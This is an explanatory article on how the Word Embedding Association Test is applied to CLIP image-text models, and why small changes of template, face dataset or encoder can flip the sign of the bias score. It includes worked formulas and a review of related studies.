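# Why word-association bias tests give unstable results for vision-language models

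## Association tests and image-text models

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for social bias in machine-learning models. It measures whether a model associates one group of people more closely with one set of ideas than with the opposite set, such as men with career words and women with family words. *ML-EAT* (2024), which proposes a multilevel version of the test, counts WEAT among the most widely adopted bias measures in computational social science. WEAT's inventors designed it for single words. Other researchers have since applied it to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, but its results are unstable in these models.

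Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, ran into this problem with CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. They compared photographs of men and women with opposed sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, placing each word in a short sentence like "a photo of a {} person". The sign of the resulting score shows whether the model links the pleasant words more with men or with women. Small changes to the sentence's grammar were enough to reverse the sign, so one wording could suggest that CLIP favours men and another, with nearly the same meaning, that it favours women.

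### From reaction times to word vectors

WEAT is based on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT with a thought experiment in which a person says "hello" to every male face and "goodbye" to every female face, and follows the same rule for male and female names that appear in between. This would be easy. If the rule were reversed for names only, each rule would still be easy alone, but alternating between them would cause delays or mistakes because people already associate male names with male faces. The slowdown measures the strength of that association. In the actual test, people sort words by pressing a left or right key. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted flower names, insect names, pleasant words and unpleasant words, and they were faster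 when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. The difference was 1.35 standard deviations; by convention, psychologists call an effect size of 0.8 large.

Even this test's results depended on an incidental choice, the order of the pairings. Across the flower task and a parallel one with musical instruments and weapons, the average slowdown was 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 milliseconds for those who did it second. In both orders, though, students were slower on average with the harder pairing, and changing the timing, the number of words per category or the assignment of keys made no noticeable difference.

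In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the human subjects with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a longer text or an image. They used GloVe, a ready-made collection that gives each word 300 numbers, derived from the words that appear near it in about 840 billion words of web text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and words that appear near similar words have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows, known as cosine similarity, is therefore a rough measure of how closely the words are related. They used it in place of reaction time, counting a high cosine as a quick response.

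In the flower-insect test, each word's score is its average cosine similarity to 25 pleasant words minus its average similarity to 25 unpleasant words. The effect size, d, is the flowers' mean score minus the insects' mean score, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Caliskan and her co-authors obtained a d of 1.50, in the same direction as the human result. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, dropping a few names that were too rare in the web text, and reproduced every human association they tested. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41), and male names were closer to career words than female names were (d = 1.81).

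WEAT effect sizes look like IAT results but mean something different, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explained in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the WEAT paper. An IAT effect size reflects how much its many subjects vary. A set of word embeddings has no subjects and resembles an average over everyone whose writing went into the web text, with no way to see how individuals differ. The WEAT effect size therefore reflects variation among words. The researchers used whole lists because most words have several meanings, which makes a comparison of two single words noisy, and using more words reduces some of that noise. The choice of words is thus part of the measurement, which is harmless as long as any sensible list gives about the same result.

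### CLIP and its shared space

WEAT requires only embeddings and a way to compare them, so its formula is not limited to words. It is tempting to extend the test to pictures with CLIP because CLIP embeds pictures and text in the same space.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the model from two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. They collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained both encoders together, in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered the similarity between that image and every other caption in the batch. Each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings. After enough batches, the embeddings of a photograph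 of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in similar directions.

This is enough to classify pictures without further training. The user writes the candidate labels as text, encodes them, and picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. Radford and colleagues used this method to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Image search encodes a text query and ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to it. An association between a group and an idea in the shared space can therefore affect search results. When Berg and colleagues searched a set of face photographs for "a photo of a smart person", the top results were heavily male.

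CLIP is a family of models. Radford and colleagues trained eight main versions. Five use ResNets, an older design, as image encoders, and three use Vision Transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches. Labels such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 identify the Vision Transformer versions by size and patch width. Each version was trained separately and has its own shared space, so a WEAT score for one version may not hold for the others.

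### Why words go into a template

GloVe has one fixed embedding per word, whereas CLIP's text encoder produces a single embedding for a whole text. It takes this embedding from the end of the sequence, after processing every word. To get CLIP's embedding of "honest", a researcher therefore has to choose what text to give it.

Radford and colleagues describe two problems with using a bare word as the text input. First, the word may be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Likewise, "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. Second, captions on the internet are rarely one word long, so a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on sentences. The usual remedy is a template, a fixed sentence with a gap for the word. Their default template, "A photo of a {label}.", raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3% over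 the bare label, and averaging the embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5%.

Radford and colleagues chose templates because they helped CLIP recognise objects. Their choice is no guide to which template to use when measuring bias, and many are equally reasonable. For example, "A photo of a {} person" and "This person is {}" both turn an adjective into a plausible caption. A person would hear no difference in attitude between the two, but CLIP gives them different embeddings because every word in a caption affects its embedding.

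### How the test reached images

Before WEAT was extended to images, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) generalised it to models that embed whole sentences. They named the result the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*.

Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan adapted the test to images in 2021 with the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). It replaces the words with photographs and drawings, for example comparing pictures that represent "male" and "female" with pictures that represent "science" and "liberal arts". According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, iEAT consists of 15 tests on only about 200 images, which come from the IAT, an image-recognition dataset and Google Image Search. Researchers must also choose which of an image network's many layers to use as the embedding, a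 choice that GloVe did not require. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) calls this choice crucial and notes that the right layer depends on the model and how it was trained.

Berg and colleagues then use the WEAT formula to compare text with images. CLIP's text encoder processes the concept words, inside their template, and its image encoder processes face photographs sorted into two groups. The results can be compared directly because they lie in a shared space, and CLIP's training adjusted the cosine between sentences and photographs. But the score now depends on the template, the set of photographs and the two encoders, and the 2017 test had no counterpart to the template or the photographs.

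Later work mixes the formats more freely. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) runs association tests on image-text encoders with words or pictures on either side. Its templates include "This is the word [WORD]" and "Here is the word [WORD]", which add as little meaning as possible to the inserted word.

An audit of CLIP "by WEAT" may, however, compare only text with text. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, collected 1,260 pictures from Google by searching for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions. They had CLIP pick the best-fitting label for each picture, first from a list of 308 personality adjectives and then from a list of 100 occupations. "Chief executive officer" was the most frequent occupation for men, and "beautician" and "housekeeper" together made up 43% of the predictions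 for women. They then used WEAT to compare the labels CLIP had given to men and to women with gendered words such as "he", "father", "she" and "mother", using only embeddings from the text encoder. The pictures affected the score only by determining which labels were tested.

Mandal and colleagues concluded that WEAT gives a useful, quantitative measure of bias in CLIP, whereas Berg and colleagues had judged it unsuitable a year earlier. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Mandal and colleagues used only one image encoder, ViT-B/32, and did not test whether rewording a prompt changed the score. They did vary the gendered words, which changed the size of the effect but not its sign. For adjectives, d was 0.70 with pronouns and words like "man" and "woman", and 1.10 with family words like "father" and "mother". Their exact figures need some caution, because the paper's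 table gives 1.47 for occupations and 0.94 for adjectives with all gendered words combined, while its text gives 1.96 and 0.21. All of these are positive, and occupations score higher in both places, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The audit also helps explain why such scores can be unstable. Among the ten most frequent adjectives, "feminine" had the strongest link to female words, with a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.007. Differences of a few thousandths become effect sizes near or above 1 once the formula divides them by an equally small standard deviation.

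### The two face datasets

Tests that compare text with faces need photographs labeled by group. Most of the photographs used in the CLIP experiments discussed here come from two collections.

- **FairFace**, which Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo published in 2021, holds 108,501 face images. Its makers aimed for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity, with seven ethnic labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Mandal and colleagues object that these categories follow those of the US Census Bureau and may build an American view into any analysis.
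- **UTKFace**, which Zhifei Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, holds about 20,000 cropped face images with five ethnic labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. The last takes in Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Berg and colleagues note that it differs from FairFace in lighting, colour quality and the angle of the portraits.

FairFace contains photographs of real people, but Berg and colleagues describe its images as the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that synthesises pictures, and say the dataset therefore protects privacy. The error doesn't affect their bias scores, which depend on the image files and the labels, but it undercuts their claim that the dataset avoids using people's faces without consent.

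### Which models the test can reach

WEAT works on any model whose embeddings the tester can obtain. Anyone can compute CLIP's embeddings because OpenAI released its trained weights. Companies that run chat models usually return only text to users and keep the embeddings inside their own systems. An outsider can still ask a chat model to assess a photograph, but that tests its written answers rather than its embeddings.

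Testers can apply association tests to image generators indirectly, by embedding the pictures they produce. *I-CARE* (2026) does this to study unlearning, the removal of a chosen concept from a trained model. It applies iEAT to pictures from a text-to-image model before and after the removal, averaging the embeddings over several random starting points, and looks for changes in the associations. As Mandal and colleagues point out, CLIP is also part of generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, so the associations in its shared space can affect pictures made by people who have never used CLIP on its own.

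## The 2022 experiment in which the bias score changed sign

The sign reversals appear in an appendix to a November 2022 paper on a different subject. In it, Berg and colleagues tried to reduce bias in CLIP, so they needed a number that would fall if they succeeded. Their method alters the prompt by placing two trained embeddings in front of every text query. A score that jumps whenever the prompt changes is an unreliable way to evaluate such a method, because the score could change whether or not the bias did.

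They also found that meaningless additions to a caption strongly affect CLIP. Before any debiasing, they put untrained placeholder tokens (tokens are the units of text the model reads) in front of captions and used the captions to search a set of Flickr photographs. The right photograph was among the top five results 85.9% of the time with no placeholder, 78.3% with one and 70.1% with two. These figures measure search accuracy rather than bias, but they make it less surprising that a small change in wording could alter a bias score.

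### The design

Berg and colleagues computed WEAT scores for gender in three versions of CLIP. RN50 uses a ResNet, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 use Vision Transformers. They took photographs from FairFace's validation set and all of UTKFace, and used opposing sets of adjectives from the 2017 WEAT paper as the concept words.

The 2022 experiment used the formula from the flower test, but replaced the flowers and insects with sentences, and the pleasant and unpleasant words with male and female faces. The researchers then made minor changes to the template's syntax and compared results across the datasets and encoders.

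According to the figure's caption, the standard deviation covers every combination of the three encoders and the datasets, while the other results come from ViT-B/32 alone.

### What happened to the sign

The scores on UTKFace and FairFace had opposite signs. Small syntactic changes to the template produced both positive and negative scores on each dataset. Berg and colleagues also reported high variance across encoders. They concluded that WEAT was unsuitable for these models and instead used two ranking measures, which they found more consistent.

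The statements about datasets and templates are hard to reconcile. If each dataset gave positive scores with some templates and negative scores with others, it is unclear what it means for UTKFace to have the opposite sign to FairFace. The paper's text does not settle this. The datasets may have disagreed under every template, with FairFace positive and UTKFace negative for one wording and the reverse for another. Or the statement about datasets may describe a single template, or an average over several, and the datasets may have agreed under some of the other wordings.

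If the two datasets disagreed under every wording, that would suggest a systematic difference between the two collections of photographs. If they disagreed only under some wordings, the disagreement would depend on the choice of template. In either case, a claim such as "CLIP favours men on FairFace" means little unless it specifies the template.

The evidence on encoders is weaker, because the reported standard deviation is calculated across both encoders and datasets. If all three encoders had scored +0.3 on FairFace and −0.3 on UTKFace (invented numbers), they would agree perfectly, but the standard deviation of the six scores would still be 0.3, entirely because the datasets differ. A large standard deviation could therefore occur whether the encoders differ a lot or barely at all.

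### An explanation without a test

Berg and colleagues suggested that the reversals "may be explained" by the fact that WEAT was designed for the embeddings of single words, while CLIP was getting long prompts. They added that May and colleagues had found that SEAT, the version of the test for whole sentences, failed for similar reasons.

This is a reasonable guess, but they ran no experiment to check it, and nothing in the appendix separates the effect of a prompt's length from that of its wording. One could score the same concept words alone, then in short templates, then in longer ones, and see whether reversals become more common as the prompts get longer.

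The guess also explains only part of their results. When they swapped FairFace for UTKFace under a fixed template, the sentences stayed the same, so prompt length cannot have directly caused the change. At most, long prompts might weaken the contrast between the two sets of concept words enough for a modest change in the photographs to flip the score's sign. The sign depends on how the text contrast aligns with the contrast between the face groups.

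Later results make prompt length look even less important, because they show that multi-word prompts do not break the test in general. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* also put its words into templates, and the test still found that CLIP models link flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones. The average effect size was above 1 in every combination of text and pictures, including those with text on only one side.

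The same study found a much less clear result for gender. The effect size averaged 0.36, where positive scores mean that women were closer to pleasant ideas, but the standard deviation was 0.46. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be negative. A small disturbance can change the sign of a weak association, whereas the link between flowers and pleasantness is strong enough to keep its sign under larger ones. This seems to explain the 2022 reversals better than prompt length does, though neither explanation has been tested directly on the same templates and photographs.

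Berg and colleagues could have learned more by including flowers and insects in their experiment. If the flower score had stayed stable while the gender score did not, that would have suggested that the formula works in CLIP and that the gender association is weak. If both scores had changed sign, that would have supported their broader criticism of WEAT.

### How far the result goes

The WEAT values appear only in a figure, and the accompanying text reports that signs changed but does not give the effect sizes. A move from +0.05 to −0.05 would mean little, because both scores indicate no clear association, whereas a move from +0.8 to −0.8 would mean that two nearly identical sentences support strong and opposite conclusions about the same model.

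The paper's discussion of the reversals reports no significance test results, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the positive and negative scores were each distinguishable from chance. The paper's definition of WEAT includes such a test, which involves regrouping the concept words into two sets of equal size in every possible way and counting how often a regrouping gives a larger difference than the real sets do.

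The experiment also covered only three encoders, all trained by OpenAI on the same data, so it could not show how WEAT behaves in a model with different training data. Gender was the only social category compared, so the experiment does not show whether scores for race or age would have reversed as easily.

Berg and colleagues pointed out that the inputs to WEAT and the ranking measures are not directly comparable, because WEAT fills a template with concept words while the ranking measures start from complete search queries. They wrote that they included the WEAT results only to illustrate how much bias measurements vary with small changes. The experiment does not show that a ranking measure would have been steadier on the same sentences, and the two ranking measures they chose can never be negative, so their scores could not have changed sign.

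The basic finding still holds, because one clear case is enough to show that a reasonable change of wording or photographs can reverse a WEAT score, and the paper reports reversals on both datasets. The appendix was too small to show how often these reversals happen or how large they are.

### No direct replication

Researchers continued to use association tests on CLIP after the verdict. Mandal and colleagues audited the model with WEAT the following year, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* later applied such tests to 131 models. But no published study appears to have repeated the 2022 template experiment on newer encoders. A replication would need to score the same concept words and faces under several templates and report each template's result separately.

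The study of 131 models is close in scale but differs in design. It covers OpenAI's original models and many later ones, and it uses six templates, but it pools the sentences from all six before computing the effect size. If one template favoured women and another favoured men, the two effects could partly cancel out, and the published score would not show this.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, come closest to a check on the datasets. They tested ViT-B/32 on photographs from both FairFace and UTKFace, keeping only people aged 20 or over in three racial groups. Their scores for men compared with women were −0.08 on FairFace and −0.36 on UTKFace, which differ a lot in size but have the same sign.

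This does not contradict the 2022 result, because the two tests measure different things. Hausladen and colleagues used a single-category version of WEAT, which has no opposed set of concept words to subtract. It scores each trait word alone and averages over all the traits, including opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly". If photographs of women are closer than photographs of men to any sentence about a person, the score is negative whatever CLIP associates with each gender. There is some sign of this in their data, where women's faces had slightly higher average similarity to the positive trait sentences in both datasets. The standard WEAT formula cancels a tendency that applies equally to both sets of words. Hausladen and colleagues also averaged over four templates, which hides any reversal between wordings.

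The closest later work on wording is *PRSM* (2025), which proposes a measure of how stable CLIP's search results are when the query is paraphrased. Changing or dropping the query's opening phrase made little difference to the top results, with consistency of about 0.89 for the first 100 images. Paraphrasing the attributes lowered consistency to between 0.63 and 0.74, although some of that drop may be legitimate because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. The opening phrase is the part of a query most like a template, so its small effect is mildly reassuring for search. These results do not carry over to WEAT, which depends on small differences between average similarities and can change sign while the top search results stay much the same.

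*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tests three versions of CLIP and two newer image-text models, SigLIP and CoCa. Some of its prompts put adjectives in a familiar template, such as "A photo of an unkind person". But it measures bias with one of the ranking measures from the 2022 paper, and it studies the effect of changing the pictures, for instance by blurring the background, rather than the wording.

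The missing experiment would take little work, because Berg and colleagues released their code, both face datasets already include gender labels, and many newer encoders have public weights.

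## How the effect size is calculated and why its sign can flip

In the formula, the sign of the score depends on a single angle, and the template, the photographs and the encoder all affect that angle. This helps explain the reversals that Berg and colleagues saw.

### The formulas

Let X and Y be the text encoder's embeddings of the pleasant and unpleasant prompts, and let A and B be the image encoder's embeddings of the men's and women's faces. The association of one concept prompt w is its average cosine similarity to the men's faces minus its average similarity to the women's:

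$$s(w) = m_A(w) - m_B(w)$$

Here m<sub>A</sub>(w) is the cosine similarity between w and a man's face, averaged over all the men's faces, and m<sub>B</sub>(w) is the same average for the women's faces.

The effect size compares the two sets of prompts:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the sign of d depends only on the numerator. A positive d means that the pleasant prompts are more strongly associated with the men's faces, relative to the women's, than the unpleasant prompts are. Both sets may still be more strongly associated with the women's faces, as long as the difference is larger for the unpleasant set.

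The permutation test uses sums instead of means. If S is the sum of the associations in X minus the sum in Y, and S<sub>i</sub> is the same quantity for regrouping i of the prompts, the p-value is

$$p = \Pr\left[S_i > S\right]$$

With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible groupings. With 25, there are more than 100 trillion, so in practice a program has to sample them. The test is one-sided, so a strong negative d comes with a p-value near 1. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies WEAT across languages, treats a negative d with a p-value above 0.95 as significant in the opposite direction.

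### One angle decides the sign

If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine of the angle between two of them equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Averaging before or after taking a dot product gives the same answer. The average similarity of w to the men's faces is therefore the dot product of w with the men's mean embedding, ā, and likewise for the women's mean embedding, b̄. This gives

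$$s(w) = w\cdot\bar a - w\cdot\bar b = w\cdot(\bar a - \bar b) = w\cdot g$$

where g is the image difference vector, the mean embedding of one face group minus that of the other. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, use this step to analyse the association of a single word. Repeating it for the two sets of prompts gives the whole numerator of d:

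$$\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y) = (\bar x - \bar y)\cdot g = t\cdot g = |t|\,|g|\cos\theta$$

Here t is the text difference vector (the mean embedding of the pleasant prompts minus that of the unpleasant prompts), and θ is the angle between t and g. The effect size d is positive if θ is below 90 degrees and negative if it is above, regardless of how many prompts and faces the test uses.

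A new template changes only t, and a new face dataset changes only g. A new encoder changes both, and CLIP's training does not ensure that the angle between them stays the same.

The closer θ is to a right angle, the smaller the change to t needed to flip the sign. The shortest change that brings the numerator to zero points directly against g and has length |t| cos θ, which is half the length of t at 60 degrees and 3.5% of it at 88 degrees. A change of the same length in most other directions has less effect, and one at right angles to g has none.

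Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/16 version have 512 entries, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, which puts them within two or three degrees of a right angle. CLIP's embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to the cosine to expect when there is no association. The sign reversals that Berg and colleagues found imply that the angle crossed 90 degrees, but they did not report the angle, so we can't tell by how much.

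The text difference vector may also change direction easily because opposites lie close together in CLIP's text space. Hausladen and colleagues compared the embeddings of bare adjectives and found that opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" were not significantly less similar to each other than adjectives from the same side were. Subtracting one set's mean embedding from the other's therefore removes most of what the embeddings contain and leaves a short vector. Its direction can change substantially even when a rewording shifts the prompt embeddings only slightly.

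### What cancels

Suppose that switching from "A photo of a {} person" to "This person is {}" added the same vector to every prompt embedding. Every association would then rise or fall by the same amount. Both means would move together and the standard deviation would stay the same, so neither t nor d would change. A template can therefore flip the sign only if it affects pleasant and unpleasant words differently, not if it just makes every sentence sound slightly more like a description of a man.

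The same holds for photographs. If a feature of the dataset, such as image quality, moved every face embedding by the same vector, it would cancel out of g. The feature changes g only if it affects men's and women's pictures differently.

This cancellation is exact only before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1, because rescaling divides each embedding by its own length, and those lengths may differ after a shared shift. Suppose a pleasant prompt has an association of 0.002, an unpleasant one has 0.001, and the new template adds 0.020 to both. The totals are 0.022 and 0.021, so the pleasant prompt still has the higher total. If the pleasant embedding now has length 1.10 and the unpleasant one has length 1.00, rescaling turns the totals into 0.020 and 0.021, and the order reverses. If both had length 1.10, the numerator and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and d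 would not change.

The length of the image difference vector cancels too. It multiplies every association, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$d = \frac{|t|\cos\theta}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,(w\cdot\hat g)}$$

where ĝ is g rescaled to length 1. If the mean embeddings of men and women moved ten times closer together along the same line, every association would shrink to a tenth of its size and d would be the same as before. A large d is therefore compatible with a tiny difference between the face groups.

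The differences in CLIP are tiny. In the study by Hausladen and colleagues, the mean cosine similarity between faces and positive descriptions was 0.2307 for men and 0.2317 for women on FairFace, and 0.2203 and 0.2245 on UTKFace. The gaps are about 0.001 and 0.004.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented but are about that size. They are the associations of two pleasant and two unpleasant prompts, first in one template and then in a reworded one. A positive association means the prompt is closer to the men's faces.

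| | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Difference of means | Standard deviation | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original template | 0.004, 0.001 | 0.002, 0.001 | +0.001 | 0.00122 | +0.82 |
| Reworded template | 0.002, 0.001 | 0.003, 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.00071 | −1.41 |

No association changed by more than 0.002, yet d went from a large effect by psychologists' standards in favour of men to an even larger one in favour of women. The difference of means is the same size in both rows, so the second d is larger only because the four associations are closer together.

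All eight associations are positive, so every prompt is closer to the men's faces in both templates. The change of sign means only that the unpleasant prompts are now more strongly associated with the men's faces than the pleasant ones are.

These values use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of prompts. The sample version divides by one fewer and gives +0.71 and −1.22. The choice never changes the sign of d, but it noticeably changes the size when the word lists are short, so a published d is hard to reproduce unless the paper states which version it uses.

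### Why d cannot exceed 2

With equal sets, the overall mean lies halfway between the two set means. Call the distance from the overall mean to either set mean h. The numerator of d is then 2h in size. The variance of all the associations is h² plus the average variance within the two sets, v. So

$$|d| = \frac{2h}{\sqrt{h^2 + v}} \le 2$$

The score reaches 2 only when v is zero, which requires all the pleasant prompts to share one association and all the unpleasant prompts to share another. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already given this maximum in a footnote to their 2016 draft, and Schröder and colleagues proved it in a different way. Their theorem applies only to sets of equal size. The maximum is higher for unequal sets, and a lemma in their appendix implies that it is 2.5 for five prompts against twenty.

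The usual labels for effect sizes are misleading for WEAT scores because these scores have an upper limit. Cohen's d, in its common form, has no limit because it divides only by the variation within groups. A WEAT score of 0.8 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.87, but the score of 1.81 for names and careers in the original WEAT paper corresponds to about 4.3. A rise in the WEAT score from 1.5 to 1.8 therefore reflects a much larger increase in separation than a rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

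With one word in each set, there is no variation within sets, so d is always +2 or −2 unless the two associations are identical. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* and showed that it makes the test easy to manipulate. In their word embeddings, "door" was more male than "curtain" when they measured gender with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they used "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size, as did a comparison of "dog" and "cat" in which the underlying difference was 0.001.

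Ethayarajh and colleagues describe these results as highly significant, with p-values of zero, but that significance is an artefact. Two words can form only two groupings, and the formula counts only groupings that score strictly higher than the real one, so p must be either 0 or 0.5. Counting the real grouping too, as is common in permutation tests, would change the zeros to 0.5. The reversals don't depend on the p-values, and they show why a test needs whole lists of words.

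### What a score can and cannot show

Schröder and colleagues checked the WEAT formulas against two requirements. A score is "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute sets, which in the CLIP test are the face groups. It is "trustworthy" if it is neutral only when every target (here, every concept prompt) is equally close to both groups.

The association of a single prompt is zero exactly when the prompt is equally close to both groups on average, so its sign shows which group the prompt is closer to. But its size cannot be compared across encoders or sets of photographs, because its largest possible value is the length of the image difference vector, which varies with both. An association of 0.003 in one version of CLIP may be a larger share of the possible range than 0.005 in another.

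The effect size, d, always lies between −2 and 2 when the sets are the same size, so its values are comparable, but it can be zero even when individual prompts are biased. Suppose the pleasant prompts have associations of 0.003 and 0.001, and the unpleasant prompts have the same two values. Every prompt is closer to the men's faces, yet d is zero. Schröder and colleagues prove this with a case in which the difference between two targets is at right angles to the difference between the attributes. The same geometry makes the sign of d unstable. If all the prompts have identical associations, d is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

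Scores are "comparable" here only in the sense that they share the same scale; a higher score does not necessarily indicate more bias. The researchers showed this by measuring how closely DistilBERT, a small language model, linked job titles to male and female words. When they used a smaller selection of job titles, the stereotypically male and female jobs separated more clearly, but d went down. This can happen because variation within each set lowers d even when the sets do not overlap.

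Their experiments also give some support to the test. In an early GPT model, where the two sets of jobs had similar associations, d was low, so large differences in d could still reflect real differences in bias. They concluded that WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size, and noted that it cannot prove a bias is absent. It is doubtful that WEAT can confirm a bias even in CLIP, because two reasonable templates can give results with opposite signs.

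### Similar scores, different patterns

*ML-EAT* addresses the loss of information by reporting results at three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary d. Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each target group, which shows which attribute set that group is closer to, regardless of the other group. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the raw cosine similarities for each of the four pairings of a target group with an attribute set.

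A large d doesn't necessarily mean that one group is closer to pleasant words and the other to unpleasant words. In the GloVe word embeddings, comparing musical instruments with weapons gives a d of 1.53, and comparing young people's names with old people's names gives 1.21. At Level 2, instruments (1.15) are closer to pleasant words and weapons (−0.59) are closer to unpleasant words. But young names (1.09) and old names (0.94) are both closer to pleasant words, the young ones slightly more so.

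Of the ten tests in the original WEAT paper, only the flower test and the instrument test had two target groups that leaned significantly in opposite directions. None of the tests on social groups did. Even the gender and career test, with a score of 1.81, found only that women's names were significantly linked to family words. Men's names had no significant link to either career or family words.

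*ML-EAT* also reports a sign reversal in CLIP, using the ViT-L/14 version trained on larger images. The test used iEAT pictures of White and Black people as the targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes. Making pictures the targets instead of prompts leaves the numerator unchanged, because t·g equals g·t, but the formula then divides by the variation across pictures.

With bare words, d was 1.05, which favoured White people. With the template "a picture that brings to mind [word]", it was −1.20, which favoured Black people. Both were statistically significant. In the Level 2 results, both groups of pictures were significantly closer to the unpleasant words with both wordings. The scores were −1.27 for White people and −1.40 for Black people with bare words, and −0.94 and −0.87 with the template.

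The change in d came from very small differences in the raw similarities. To two decimal places, both groups were 0.02 closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones without the template, and 0.01 closer with it. The difference between the groups, which determines the sign of d, is too small to see at that precision.

This result suggests that even scores that look strong can change sign. A d of 1.05 is large only relative to the variation among the pictures, which is small. By contrast, the flower test score only moved from 1.88 to 1.84 when the template was added. In that test, the two target groups leaned in opposite directions at Level 2 both with and without the template.

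### The single-category version

The single-category test that Hausladen and colleagues used takes the association of one prompt, s(w), and divides it by the variation across images:

$$d(w) = \frac{s(w)}{\text{std}_{i \in A \cup B}\cos(w,i)}$$

They chose it because nobody had confirmed that words which people treat as opposites are also opposites in CLIP's embedding space.

The numerator is now w·g. It contains no text difference vector, so a shift shared by all prompts does not cancel. Subtracting each face's similarity to a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a person", can remove some of that shift. Hausladen and colleagues do this in their main analysis.

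Single-category scores also tend to be much smaller than standard ones, because individual faces vary far more than group averages do. If single faces vary by about 0.0125 in their similarity to a sentence, a gap of 0.001 between men and women gives a score of 0.08. The standard test averages over all the faces first, which removes that variation from the denominator, so the same gap can contribute to a d close to 2. A single-category score of 0.08 and a standard score of 0.8 therefore can't be ranked against each other.

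### What the permutation test leaves out

In Berg and colleagues' version of the CLIP test, the permutation test regroups the concept prompts and holds everything else fixed. A low p-value means that randomly regrouping the prompts, with the same template, faces and encoder, would rarely produce such a large difference. It gives no information about results with another template or face dataset. This is why the two opposite results in *ML-EAT* could both be significant, although that test regrouped the pictures instead of the prompts.

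A large d does not guarantee a low p-value, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out. The p-value also depends on the number of prompts. For two equal sets with n prompts in total, the values of d across all regroupings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√(n − 1). That is 0.52 for eight prompts per set and 0.29 for 25. A d of 0.5 could therefore easily arise by chance with eight prompts per set, but would be fairly unusual with 25. With two prompts per set, as in the worked example, the standard deviation is 1.15, so neither +0.82 nor −1.41 would be surprising.

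WEAT averages the cosine similarities before it computes either d or the p-value, so widely scattered similarities can give the same result as tightly clustered ones. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue that this creates false confidence, and they prefer to model the individual similarities statistically.

The objection is stronger against d than against the p-value. Dividing by the variation among averages can make a small difference look large, as it does in the CLIP figures. But if the two sets of prompts are interchangeable, a permutation test gives a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in twenty, with or without averaging first.

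Averaging is also less of a problem for faces than for short word lists, because face datasets are large. Individual similarities in *ML-EAT*'s CLIP results typically have a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. With 5,000 faces each of men and women and a standard deviation of 0.015, the random error in the gap between the groups would be about 0.0003, so another sample of the same size from the same collection would probably change a gap of 0.004 very little. A collection with different lighting, poses or expressions could change it much more. The permutation test cannot detect this because every regrouping of the prompts uses the same photographs.

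## What a change of template does to the score

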